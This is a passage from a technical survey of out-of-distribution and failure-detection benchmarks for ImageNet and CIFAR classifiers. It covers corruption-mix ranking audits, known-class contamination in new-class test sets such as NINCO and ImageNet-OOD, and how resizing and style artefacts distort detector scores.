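| Groups | Same winner in every group (discovery) | Certified for every mix | Unresolved | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
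| Four corruption families | 15 of 18 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 corruption types | 14 of 18 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

The last three columns cover only the comparisons with the same winner in every group. At the family level, the other three comparisons all reversed under some mix. At the type level, three of the other four reversed and one remained unresolved.

The winner reversed in only one comparison, between the logit difference and energy at severity 5. The score that had won on every corruption type in the discovery images lost by at least five points under some mix of the confirmation images. This may partly be chance, because the search used the confirmation images themselves to find the worst mix for the winner. The mixes that had looked worst on the discovery images produced no reversal of one point or more in any of the 14 comparisons. Some samples at severity 5 also include few correctly classified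 images. On impulse noise, where the error rate is 93%, there are only about 24 among 342 images.

For these four scores, the proportions of the corruption families hardly affect the ranking. That is reassuring for published comparisons of similar scores, but all four come from the same logits. The audit included no scores based on feature distances, which may shift more from one corruption to another. It also treated each severity separately, so it didn't test mixes of mild and severe corruption, where error rates differ most. Movahhedrad and colleagues point out that the results concern one network and one benchmark and don't extend to unseen corruptions.

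The certificates are also exact only for the 342 confirmation images. An additional check resampled the source images in 2,000 bootstrap rounds. All 15 family-level winners had 95% intervals above −1 point at the mix that had looked worst for them on the discovery images. A guarantee for new images under every mix would need far more data. Even with all 50,000 source images, the paper's basic worst-case formula gives a margin of at least five AUROC points for the 18 family-level comparisons.

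### Aligning scores across corruption types

The remedy that Movahhedrad and colleagues examine is to replace each score with its percentile among images with the same corruption. Every detector's scores then have the same distribution in every group. If $\Delta_g$ is the AUROC gap within group $g$, the pooled gap becomes:

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{\sum_g q_g\,\pi_g(1-\pi_g)\,\Delta_g}{p(1-p)}$$

All the weights are positive, so a detector that beats another in every group now also beats it under every mix. In the three-type example, alignment puts A's errors in the upper half of the percentiles and its correct answers in the lower half for each type. This raises A's pooled AUROC from 0.67 to 1.00, while B's stays at 0.71.

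Alignment did not change the number of certified, unresolved or reversed comparisons on ImageNet-C. It had a much larger effect in a second experiment by Movahhedrad and colleagues, which compared 35 uncertainty scores for a language model's answers to four sets of questions. On the confirmation data, 239 pairs of scores had the same winner in all four sets, and 66 of these reversed under some mix before alignment, but none did afterward. In a smaller test with another language model, the only reversal remained after alignment but shrank from 3.7 points to 2.6, with an interval that included zero. Percentiles estimated on one sample align new data only approximately, so the theorem's guarantee is also approximate.

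Alignment also discards the information that some corruptions cause more errors than others. In the equal mix of mild brightness changes and severe impulse noise, where the error rates are 24.7% and 93.0%, a perfect failure detector has a pooled AUROC of 100% before alignment. Afterwards, its pooled AUROC falls to 76%, because an impulse-noise error can have a percentile as low as 7 while a correctly classified bright image can have one as high as 75. Using percentiles in deployment would also require knowing which corruption each incoming image has. Percentiles are more useful for checking a ranking. If the top-ranked detector changes after alignment, the original result depended on how the detectors score one corruption relative to another.

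## Choosing new-class test images and removing those that show known objects

A test of new-class detection needs photographs that show none of the classes the classifier was trained on. These are hard to find for ImageNet-1k because its 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph. Most benchmark makers start from another dataset, compare its class names with ImageNet's and keep the classes that don't match. Many of the images they keep show an ImageNet class anyway, and the test counts it as an error when a detector correctly accepts one of them.

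### How known objects get past a comparison of names

ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree from broad to narrow. ImageNet-21K has classes at many levels of this tree, and ImageNet-1K is a subset of them. Removing the 1,000 trained classes from ImageNet-21K therefore leaves broader and narrower names for the same things among the "new" classes. For example, "bear" remains although "brown bear" is a trained class, and "rainbow lorikeet" remains although "lorikeet" is a trained class.

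Removing every ancestor and descendant of a trained class still leaves some images of known objects, because WordNet is missing some links. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives the example of "police dog", which WordNet does not link to any breed, although most of its photographs show German shepherds, a trained class.

A photograph can also contain several objects. Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and the "striped" category in Textures contains zebras. Other classes look alike. Violas are hard to tell from violins unless the two are side by side, so images labelled "viola" (a new class) may show violins (a trained class). Yang and colleagues found that many photographs from the new class "basin" could equally well be labelled "lakeside", a trained class.

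Bitterwolf and colleagues call contamination "categorical" if the class itself overlaps with a training class and "incidental" if the class is new but a particular image also shows an object from a training class. Researchers can catch categorical contamination by reading the class list carefully, but they have to look at the images to find incidental contamination.

### The NINCO audit

Before building their own test set, NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of 11 existing sets and searched them for objects from the trained classes, including objects in the background. They left unclear images out of the calculation. These are the shares they found:

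| Dataset | Source of the images | Images showing a trained class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 categories of scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Photographs of species from iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | Classes from the 2010 edition of ImageNet | 26.9% |
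| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs from Flickr | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

(ImageNet-1K-OOD is not the same dataset as ImageNet-OOD, which Yang and colleagues built later.)

With 400 images per set, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. This makes the order of neighbouring rows uncertain, but not the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

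The Places set contains 50 categories that were selected and described as absent from ImageNet. They include "hayfield" and "cornfield", although "hay" and "corn" are trained classes. Most of the "underwater" images show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are also trained classes. The largest group in Species is fungi, which largely overlaps with the trained class "mushroom".

OpenOOD v1.5 includes two heavily contaminated sets, SSB-hard and Textures. SSB-hard makes up half of the benchmark's near-OOD average. The benchmark's version of Textures has 5,160 images, the same number as a reduced version that leaves out four overlapping categories, such as "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed". The audit still found trained classes in 20.0% of that reduced version.

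The audit's standard is strict, since it counts any image with a visible known object, even in the background. Counting only main subjects would give lower rates. Someone might reasonably want a detector to flag an unknown animal in front of some oranges, but the classifier's answer "orange" would also be correct. Leaving such images out of the test avoids having to decide whether the detector should flag them.

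### The limit that contamination sets

Suppose a share $c$ of the "OOD" images shows a trained class. Let $A_{\text{new}}$ be the probability that a truly new image scores higher than an in-distribution one, and $A_{\text{known}}$ the same probability for a contaminated image. A randomly chosen "OOD" image is contaminated with probability $c$, so the test measures:

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c)\,A_{\text{new}} + c\,A_{\text{known}}$$

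A perfect detector has $A_{\text{new}} = 1$. If the contaminated images are indistinguishable from in-distribution ones, each has an even chance of scoring higher, so $A_{\text{known}} = 1/2$ and:

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c) + \frac{c}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

FPR95 uses the threshold that accepts 95% of the in-distribution images. That threshold therefore also accepts about 95% of the contaminated images and none of the new-class images, so FPR95 is about $0.95c$.

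With $c = 0.5$, the perfect detector gets an AUROC of 75% and an FPR95 of 47.5%. MSP on a ResNet-50 gets a slightly better AUROC, 76.02%, on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets.

Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose again that $c = 0.5$. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.95 on new images and scores known objects the same way as ordinary photographs, so its measured AUROC is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725. Detector B has an AUROC of 0.85 on new images, but it often fails to recognise known objects in unusual settings and ranks them above ordinary photographs 75% of the time. Its measured AUROC is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.80, which is higher than A's.

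Real detectors do benefit in this way. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on the EVA02-L classifier and reported the best result for each dataset, both on the full sets and on the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned. Here are their figures next to the limits that follow from the audit's rates, in percent:

| Dataset | AUROC limit | Best AUROC, full set | FPR95 limit | Best FPR95, full set | Best FPR95, cleaned sample |
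|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 70.3 | 94.6 | 56.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Species | 71.5 | 88.4 | 54.2 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| SSB-easy | 73.3 | 92.1 | 50.7 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SSB-hard | 79.2 | 92.7 | 39.5 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| C-OOD | 80.9 | 96.6 | 36.3 | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 84.0 | 83.3 | 30.5 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| 360OpenSet | 86.6 | 97.0 | 25.6 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Textures | 87.2 | 94.1 | 24.3 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
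| ImageNet-O | 89.9 | 95.8 | 19.2 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| OpenImage-O | 97.6 | 98.8 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| iNaturalist plants | 98.8 | 99.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

On ten of the 11 sets, the best AUROC is above the supposed limit for a perfect detector. The assumption behind the limit must therefore be wrong for these images, because detectors can tell many of them apart from ordinary ImageNet photographs. For example, the classifier was trained to recognize poles, but a picture of a pole beside an empty desert road looks little like a typical ImageNet photograph of one.

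The first formula gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. ViM has the best AUROC on Places before and after cleaning, at 94.6% and 98.3%. Solving for $A_{\text{known}}$ gives about 0.92, so ViM ranks contaminated images above in-distribution ones in roughly nine pairs out of ten. Under the audit's definition it should not flag these images, but doing so raises its benchmark score. The limit is what a detector would score if it recognised every known object, and a score above it on a contaminated set is not evidence of better new-class detection.

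### How cleaning changes scores and rankings

The best FPR95, averaged over the 11 sets, falls from 22.6% on the full sets to 12.2% on the cleaned samples. Contamination probably accounts for most, but not all, of this drop. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 detectors separately for each column, using the test results themselves. The cleaned samples have only 151 to 383 images, so their figures are noisier, and the lowest of 21 noisy figures tends to be too low.

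For a cleaner comparison, Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the classifier and the detector fixed and scored the same 400 images before and after removing the contaminated ones. With a vision transformer, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points on Species and 19.6 on Places for MSP, and by 33.2 and 26.3 points for the Mahalanobis score. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector had wrongly accepted, according to the labels, contained an object from a training class.

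Contamination can lower the scores of better systems more. For example, one photograph shows a flying fox, which is a new class, with oranges, a known class, in the background. The vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence for MSP to accept the image, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so MSP flagged the image, and the benchmark counted this as correct.

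Rankings on NINCO also differ from those on the older sets. For one vision transformer, the best detector changed from ViM to Mahalanobis. Relative Mahalanobis, which scores an image by its distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the training data as a whole, rose from sixth place to second. Contamination may have caused some of these changes, but this comparison cannot separate its effect from that of NINCO's different classes. Ranking the detectors on both an old set and its cleaned sample would separate the two effects, and Bitterwolf and colleagues released all 2,715 cleaned images for such checks.

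### Checking every image: NINCO

For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues first chose candidate classes and checked each against WordNet's definitions, Wikipedia and biological classifications. They rejected a class if it fitted any of the words in a trained class's label. For example, they rejected Sumatran orangutans because one label includes "orangutan", even though the scientific name beside it refers only to the Bornean species. But they did not count northern elephant seals as members of the trained class "sea lion" because, among other differences, elephant seals lack external ears.

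They then looked at every image themselves. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the screen showed the five trained classes that a vision transformer ranked most likely. They removed an image if an object from a trained class was even partly visible, if they could not decide, or if the new object was missing. The new object can be missing because wildlife photographs often show only an animal's tracks or remains.

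The resulting dataset has 5,879 images in 64 classes, 35 of which come from Species. The network's five guesses, shown to the people checking each image, can still leave out an object that is in it, but the checkers could also spot objects that were not on the list.

Results by class are more informative than the average. A vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score had a mean FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, usually as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, usually as bagels, but none of the gramophones. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class.

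They also supply 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black or white pictures, which any detector should flag. A detector fails one of these tests if it accepts more than 10% of the images. With a ConvNeXt network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM beat MSP on NINCO, with a mean FPR95 of 41.5% against 47.2%. But ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image, which a camera failure could produce, while MSP accepted none.

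### Filtering classes: ImageNet-OOD

Checking images one at a time limits the size of a test set. Yang and colleagues put most of their effort into selecting classes instead. They started from ImageNet-21K and narrowed it down in six steps:

1. They removed the trained classes and all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet.
2. They removed the classes filed under "organism", where everyday and scientific categories overlap. "Herbivore" contains photographs of cattle, for example, but WordNet does not connect the two. This left 5,074 candidates.
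3. They kept only "sister" classes, which share a direct parent with a trained class, as "coffee maker" does with "microwave". This left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs to compare, instead of about five million.
4. They compared example images for each pair and picked 1,000 classes that a person could tell from the trained ones.
5. They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably group with a trained one. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat would not clearly be new to it. Yang and colleagues therefore widened each trained class to the broadest WordNet category that contained no other trained class, and dropped any candidate inside it.
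6. They examined the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet's validation images in a network's feature space, and removed classes and images that looked the same. "Aqualung" went at this stage, because nearly all its photographs show scuba divers.

The final set has 31,807 images from 637 classes. The class selection took about 20 hours and the last review about six.

Six hours would allow less than 0.7 seconds per image, which is too short to inspect every one. Some images therefore probably still incidentally show objects from trained classes, although Rozumnyi and colleagues describe the set as inspected image by image. The class list includes paella, risotto and omelettes, which people usually photograph on plates, and "plate" is a trained class. The set also has no animal classes, so it cannot test confusions like the one between fur seals and sea lions.

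Results on ImageNet-OOD raise doubts about published gains. On OpenImage-O, average AUROC was 4.3 points higher for ViM than for MSP, and 3.3 points higher for the maximum logit. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM had no gain over MSP and the maximum logit gained only 0.7 points. Contamination by known objects can explain little of this difference, because OpenImage-O's contamination rate is only 4.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to detectors' sensitivity to the appearance of images from other sources.

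### Using ImageNet's own labelling errors: Fi-ImageNet-1k

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues collected new-class images from the same source as the in-distribution ones by picking out mislabelled validation images that fit none of the 1,000 classes. ReImageNet, a project that relabelled all 50,000 validation images, had left 2,597 without a class. Its annotators had marked 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain".

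For each of these images, the new annotators saw five kinds of evidence:

- a description by the AI model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the trained classes that an image-and-text model ranked closest
- the trained classes that people often confuse with the original label

Two annotators independently labeled each image as OOD, in-distribution or ambiguous. To label an image OOD, an annotator had to name the object and confirm that no object from a training class was visible anywhere in the image. If the two annotators agreed, their label was final. If not, a third annotator joined them, and the image was labeled ambiguous unless all three reached the same conclusion.

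They accepted 655 images (25.2%) as OOD, found a trained class in 962 and excluded 980 as ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as belonging to no class, they confirmed only 205 as OOD and found a trained object in 197. People who know the label set well can evidently overlook a trained class, which is a reason to require more than one opinion when cleaning a dataset.

The 655 images cover 522 different concepts. In 358 of them, the object is a close relative of the original class, such as a tayra labelled "weasel". Others show something less closely related to the class, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

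Detectors do badly on this set. Across 30 classifiers, each paired with its best of 21 detectors, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%. DINOv3-7B, a very large network pretrained without labels, achieved this with a version of relative Mahalanobis that first scales the feature vectors to length one. ResNet-50's best result was 80.2%.

The images are recognisable, however. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested image-and-text models, scoring each photograph by whether it matched ImageNet's class names better than a list of other names. With a list that GPT-5.4 generated, the best FPR95 was about 51%. With the 522 correct names, which no real detector would have, it was 6.0%. The models' features therefore contain most of the information needed to separate these images from the trained classes.

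Part of the difficulty may come from ImageNet's training images, which came from the same collection process and probably include similar mistakes. A network trained on tayras labelled "weasel" may accept another tayra as a known class. The images also make the choice of detection target matter more. A new-class detector should flag them, but a shift detector should accept them, because they come from the same source as the training data. A low score on Fi-ImageNet-1k therefore does not show that a detector meant for altered images works badly.

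### Sampling error in FPR95

A set of 655 images is small, and its sampling error is easy to calculate. Each image is either accepted or flagged, so for a fixed threshold the standard error of an FPR95 of $p$ on $n$ independent images is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 655 images, the standard error is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 1.95 percentage points. At 64.4% it is 1.87 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 60.7% to 68.1%. EVA02-L's best FPR95 on NINCO is 16.9%, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

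On DINOv3-7B, the best detector is 2.8 points ahead of the next. Both scored the same images, so the standard error of the difference depends on how often they disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the $n$ images and the gap is small, the standard error is approximately $\sqrt{d/n}$. That is 1.2 points if they disagree on 10% of the images and 2.1 points if they disagree on 30%. The lead might be real in the first case and could easily be chance in the second.

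To test whether 655 images could give a stable ranking, Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of that size from each of 14 other test sets. The order of the 21 detectors stayed almost the same, with average rank correlations of at least 0.95, though the top few could change places.

The formula treats images as independent, which can be badly wrong if a set has few classes. For NINCO's 5,879 images, it gives a standard error of about 0.6 points for the vision transformer's FPR95 of 27.5%. But the results for individual classes range from 0% to 98%, with a standard deviation of nearly 30 points. If the 64 classes are treated as a sample of all the new classes a system might meet, the standard error of their mean is about 3.7 points, six times as large. Adding more photographs of the same classes would hardly reduce it. Fi-ImageNet-1k has far fewer images, but they cover 522 concepts,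 so this problem affects it much less.

### Selecting images by a classifier's mistakes

Some benchmark makers select difficult images by running a classifier and keeping those it gets wrong. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images from ImageNet-21K that a ResNet-50 assigned to a trained class with high confidence. Galil and colleagues tested 525 classifiers on it, with MSP as the detector, and that ResNet-50 did worst.

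We can learn little from this result about how good the ResNet-50 is. Suppose two equally good classifiers each accept 20% of a pool of new-class images, and half of the images that fool one also fool the other. A test made only from the images that fool the first would give the first an FPR of 100% and the second an FPR of 50%. The same bias affects comparisons between detectors on one network. Images chosen for their high softmax confidence are hard for MSP by design, so another score can look better than it would on randomly chosen images.

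Selecting images that a classifier is confident about can also increase contamination. If 10% of a pool shows trained objects, and the classifier is confident about 80% of those images and 10% of the rest, then 47% of the selected images show trained objects. Anyone who selects images this way needs to remove those afterwards.

Galil and colleagues build a separate test for each classifier to avoid favouring any one of them. Their benchmark, C-OOD, starts from filtered ImageNet-21K classes with 200 images each. The difficulty score for each class is the classifier's average confidence on 150 of its images. They sort the classes by this score and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes, from the easiest to the hardest. They then pick 11 groups at equal steps along this range as severity levels 0 to 10. They test on the other 50 images from each class, so that no image is used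 both to set the difficulty and to measure the result.

The drawback is that two classifiers are no longer tested on the same images. If one has an AUROC of 90% at level 5 and another has 85%, each figure measures performance on classes of median difficulty for that model. The first model could still do worse than the second on any particular set of classes.

Galil and colleagues argue that level 10 does allow a direct comparison between models. Suppose model A does better on its own hardest classes than model B does on its own. A should do at least as well on B's hardest classes as on its own, so it must also beat B on B's hardest classes. This argument holds only if the group with the highest average confidence also has the lowest AUROC, which need not be true. If all in-distribution images have a confidence of 0.6, a class whose images all have 0.55 has an AUROC of 1. A class with half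 its images at 0.99 and half at 0 has a lower average confidence, 0.495, but an AUROC of only 0.5.

Contamination probably also does the most damage at level 10, because images of trained objects tend to get high confidence. At that level, detection was close to chance for all 525 models. The audit found trained objects in 38.2% of the C-OOD images it sampled, though some of the hardest classes are truly new. One is the viceroy butterfly, which every model mistook for a monarch more than half the time.

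The models ranked similarly at neighbouring levels (the correlation between levels 4 and 5 was 0.99) but less similarly at levels further apart (0.58 between levels 5 and 10). A result at a middle level is therefore a poor guide to which model handles the hardest classes best.

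## Checking whether a detector responds to resizing, compression or style instead of content

A set of new-class photographs with no known objects in it can still be a poor test if its makers collected or processed the images differently from the in-distribution ones. A detector can then separate the two groups without recognising any object. Suppose every ImageNet photograph is sharp and every new-class photograph is slightly blurred. A score that measures only blur would get an AUROC of 100%, but it would also flag a blurred photograph of an ostrich, which is an ImageNet class. Two of the most popular test sets for CIFAR-10 classifiers had a similar flaw.

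### The resized LSUN and ImageNet sets

CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so anyone who wants to use larger photographs as OOD images has to shrink them. ODIN came with shrunken versions of ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scenes, and many later papers tested on these images. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found in *CSI* that faulty resizing had left artificial noise in the images.

To find out how much the noise gave away, they wrote a detector that uses no neural network. It starts from an image's total variation, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs:

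$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

The score is the distance from the average total variation of the $M$ training images:

$$s_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \Big|\,\text{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\text{TV}(x_m)\Big|$$

A row of four pixels with the values 10, 12, 11 and 13 has a total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighboring pixels, of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. If noise changes the values to 10, 20, 8 and 19, the total variation rises to 365. If the training average is 20, the scores, which are the distances from that average, are 11 and 345.

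Here are the AUROCs, in percent, of this smoothness score with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set. The other two columns are for trained networks from the same paper, an ordinary classifier scored with MSP and a network that learned without class labels by predicting how far an image had been rotated.

| OOD set | Smoothness score | MSP | Rotation predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original files | 95.7 | 90.7 | 89.2 |
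| LSUN (FIX) | 44.1 | 87.5 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet, original files | 90.5 | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 52.8 | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| SVHN house numbers | 85.9 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 | 79.0 |

The smoothness score beat the classifier's MSP on both of the original sets, but it was close to chance on the "FIX" sets, the replacements that Tack and colleagues made with a correct resizing operation. With the correction, the rotation predictor also went from two points ahead of MSP on the original ImageNet files to four points behind on the new ones.

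The FIX sets contain a new selection of photographs, so resizing may not explain every change in the table. A result near 50% rules out only this one statistic as a way to tell the sets apart. The SVHN row shows that pixel statistics can differ without any processing fault, probably because house numbers have plainer surfaces than the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

Ahmed and Courville (2019) had raised the problem a year earlier in *Detecting semantic anomalies*. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a simple statistical model, to pixels and used it to detect images from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Its average precision, a way of calculating AUPR, was 99.03% on resized images and 96.84% on cropped ones. The high figure for cropped images suggests that resizing was not the only difference between the sources. When the OOD images came from a class held out of CIFAR-10,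 average precision fell to 11.17%, close to the 10% that a random score would get if one image in ten came from that class.

Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out classes from a single dataset, so that all images share the same collection and processing. This does not remove every shortcut. For example, race cars in ImageNet usually appear on race tracks, so a detector could respond to the track instead of the car. Ahmed and Courville also advise repeating the test with different classes held out, so that no single shortcut determines the result.

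### Relabelling and resizing in the semantically coherent benchmark

A detector that got a near-perfect score on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet had to tell CIFAR's dogs from ImageNet's dogs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, considered this a useless skill. They found 1,207 images of CIFAR-10's classes among the 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet test images and moved them to the images that a detector should accept. They then tested three detectors on the old and new versions, using the networks that the detectors' makers had released:

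| Detector | AUROC, old | AUROC, new | FPR95, old | FPR95, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 99.8 | 88.8 | 0.46 | 55.0 |
| Energy | 99.5 | 90.4 | 1.56 | 50.6 |
| MCD | 99.9 | 88.9 | 0.01 | 68.6 |

MCD, which trains two classifiers to disagree about out-of-distribution images, had the best FPR95 on the old version and the worst on the new one.

These falls mix two causes. According to Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, the new benchmark also got rid of resizing artefacts. A rough calculation separates the two. After the relabelling, 1,207 of the 11,207 images to accept, or 10.8%, come from Tiny-ImageNet. If ODIN's scores had stayed the same, and these images had scored like the rest of Tiny-ImageNet, its AUROC would have been:

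$$0.892 \times 0.998 + 0.108 \times 0.5 = 0.944$$

The measured figure is 5.6 points lower. The same calculation leaves 3.8 points for energy and 5.6 for MCD, which probably come from the cleaner resizing. The true effect of resizing could be larger. A CIFAR-10 classifier should find a Tiny-ImageNet dog more familiar than an object it was never trained on, and in that case relabelling alone would have lowered the figure less.

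### Changing only the interpolation method

Anirudh and Thiagarajan measured the effect of resizing directly by shrinking 10,000 LSUN test images with four interpolation methods from Pillow, an image-processing library. Shrinking a picture from 256 to 32 pixels on each side leaves one new pixel for every 64 old ones. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one of the 64 and discards the rest, which produces jagged edges and false patterns known as aliasing. The other three methods compute weighted averages of many pixels.

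With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the FPR95s were as follows, in percent:

| Detector | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| Gram matrices | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The Gram-matrix detector checks whether correlations among a network's features stay within the ranges seen in training. It ranks first when images are resized with nearest-neighbour interpolation, but third or last with the other three interpolation methods, as its AUROC falls from 99.2% to about 91%. All four versions show the same scenes, so only the interpolation can explain the change. AMP, the method that Anirudh and Thiagarajan proposed, also benefits from the aliasing that nearest-neighbour interpolation causes, but much less. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set,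 the Gram-matrix detector again leads with nearest-neighbour interpolation and falls behind AMP with the other three.

To make such a test reproducible, papers should name the resizing library and its version as well as the method. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, switched to Lanczos because they found that linear interpolation left severe aliasing, which made OOD images easy to detect. In the table, however, the bilinear results are close to the Lanczos ones. The likely reason is that Pillow averages over a wider area when it shrinks an image, while some other libraries use only the few nearest pixels.

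The result can also depend on which of the two datasets the evaluator resizes. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites an experiment by Heng and colleagues with CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. Their model's AUROC was 0.999 when they enlarged the small CIFAR-10 images, which blurs them, but 0.502 when they shrank the faces instead. The first score alone would have been misleading, because the model could not tell faces from animals and vehicles without the blur.

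### Sensitivity to style: the ImageNet-OOD experiments

Resizing faults are less of a concern for ImageNet-1k, where most test images are large photographs, but test sets can still differ in style. Yang and colleagues studied this with two datasets. ImageNet-OOD changes mainly the content, using new classes from ImageNet-1k's parent collection. ImageNet-R changes mainly the style, with 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 classes used in training.

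Comparing AUROCs directly would be unfair if the renditions were further from ImageNet overall. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each test image to the closest ImageNet image, using the features of a separate network. This network was trained without labels on PASS, a photograph collection designed to replace ImageNet. They divided each dataset into 100 subsets of images at similar distances and used a ResNet-50 classifier to compute an AUROC for each subset against ImageNet.

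At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct all detected the renditions in ImageNet-R better than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each dataset's AUROCs. For energy, the 95% confidence interval for the line's value at a distance of zero was 0.850 to 0.874 on ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals didn't overlap for ViM or ReAct either, but they did for MSP.

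This is good evidence that the three newer scores respond more strongly to style than to new content, but its strength depends on the features used for matching. A network trained to ignore colour or texture would place a cartoon ostrich close to a photographed one, so images matched at a "similar distance" could still look very different. The scores may also reflect classifier errors, because ResNet-50 misclassifies many renditions.

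A second measurement deals with the errors by counting only images that the classifier gets right. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images, then checked how many correctly classified images it flagged as well, in percent:

| Detector | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Maximum logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
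| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ReAct | 27.1 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 57.8 | 92.3 | 83.1 |

ViM flags about four points more of the clean photographs than MSP does, but 32 points more of the corrupted photographs that the classifier still recognises. Under the new-class and failure rules, every flag on these corrupted photographs is a false alarm, so a test with only clean photographs would miss most of ViM's extra false alarms.

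Among the images on which ViM and MSP disagree most, ViM tends to flag pictures that look like textures. ASH-B, which simplifies the network's features before scoring them, tends to flag pictures containing text. Yang and colleagues observed that such images are more common in OpenImage-O than in ImageNet-OOD, which would help to explain why both detectors beat MSP on the first set but not on the second. They inspected only the 12 most extreme images per dataset, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

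*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that differences in style and image quality also substantially affected the detection results of models that learn from images paired with text.

### The zoomed ostrich and the untrained networks

Yang and colleagues also zoomed in on one ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. Before the zoom, ResNet-50 was almost 100% confident in the right answer, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked the photograph as more normal than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After the zoom, ResNet-50 was still right, with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked it as more normal than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. That figure fell to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct.

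The caption to this experiment gives the falls as 38.4% for ViM and 39.6% for ReAct. The ReAct figure does not match the text, where the fall from 100% to 61.4% is 38.6 points. Either way, the example shows that a harmless change can alter a detector's score a lot while the classifier's answer stays the same. It does not show how often this happens, because it is a single image that Yang and colleagues may have picked for its effect. Zooming in on a thousand correctly classified photographs and reporting the spread of rank changes would answer that question with little effort.

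Yang and colleagues' last test used networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about any dataset, so no image is in-distribution for it, and they argue that a sound detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on every dataset. They tested seven detectors on five such ResNet-50s, using ImageNet-R, ImageNet-OOD and the blur and noise types of ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

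With a random network, ImageNet-OOD scored near 0.5, but blurred images scored higher and noisy images lower. Even a random network transforms pixels, and blur changes its outputs in a consistent direction. The same pattern appeared with two other convolutional architectures, except for ViM on one of them. Yang and colleagues published these results as plots, without exact figures.

The test shows that a detector's formula can respond to image statistics even when the network contains no knowledge of objects, but not that trained networks have the same biases. The random networks ranked ImageNet-R's renditions as more normal than ImageNet photographs, while the trained network's detectors flagged the renditions more readily than new classes. Training evidently reversed the effect.

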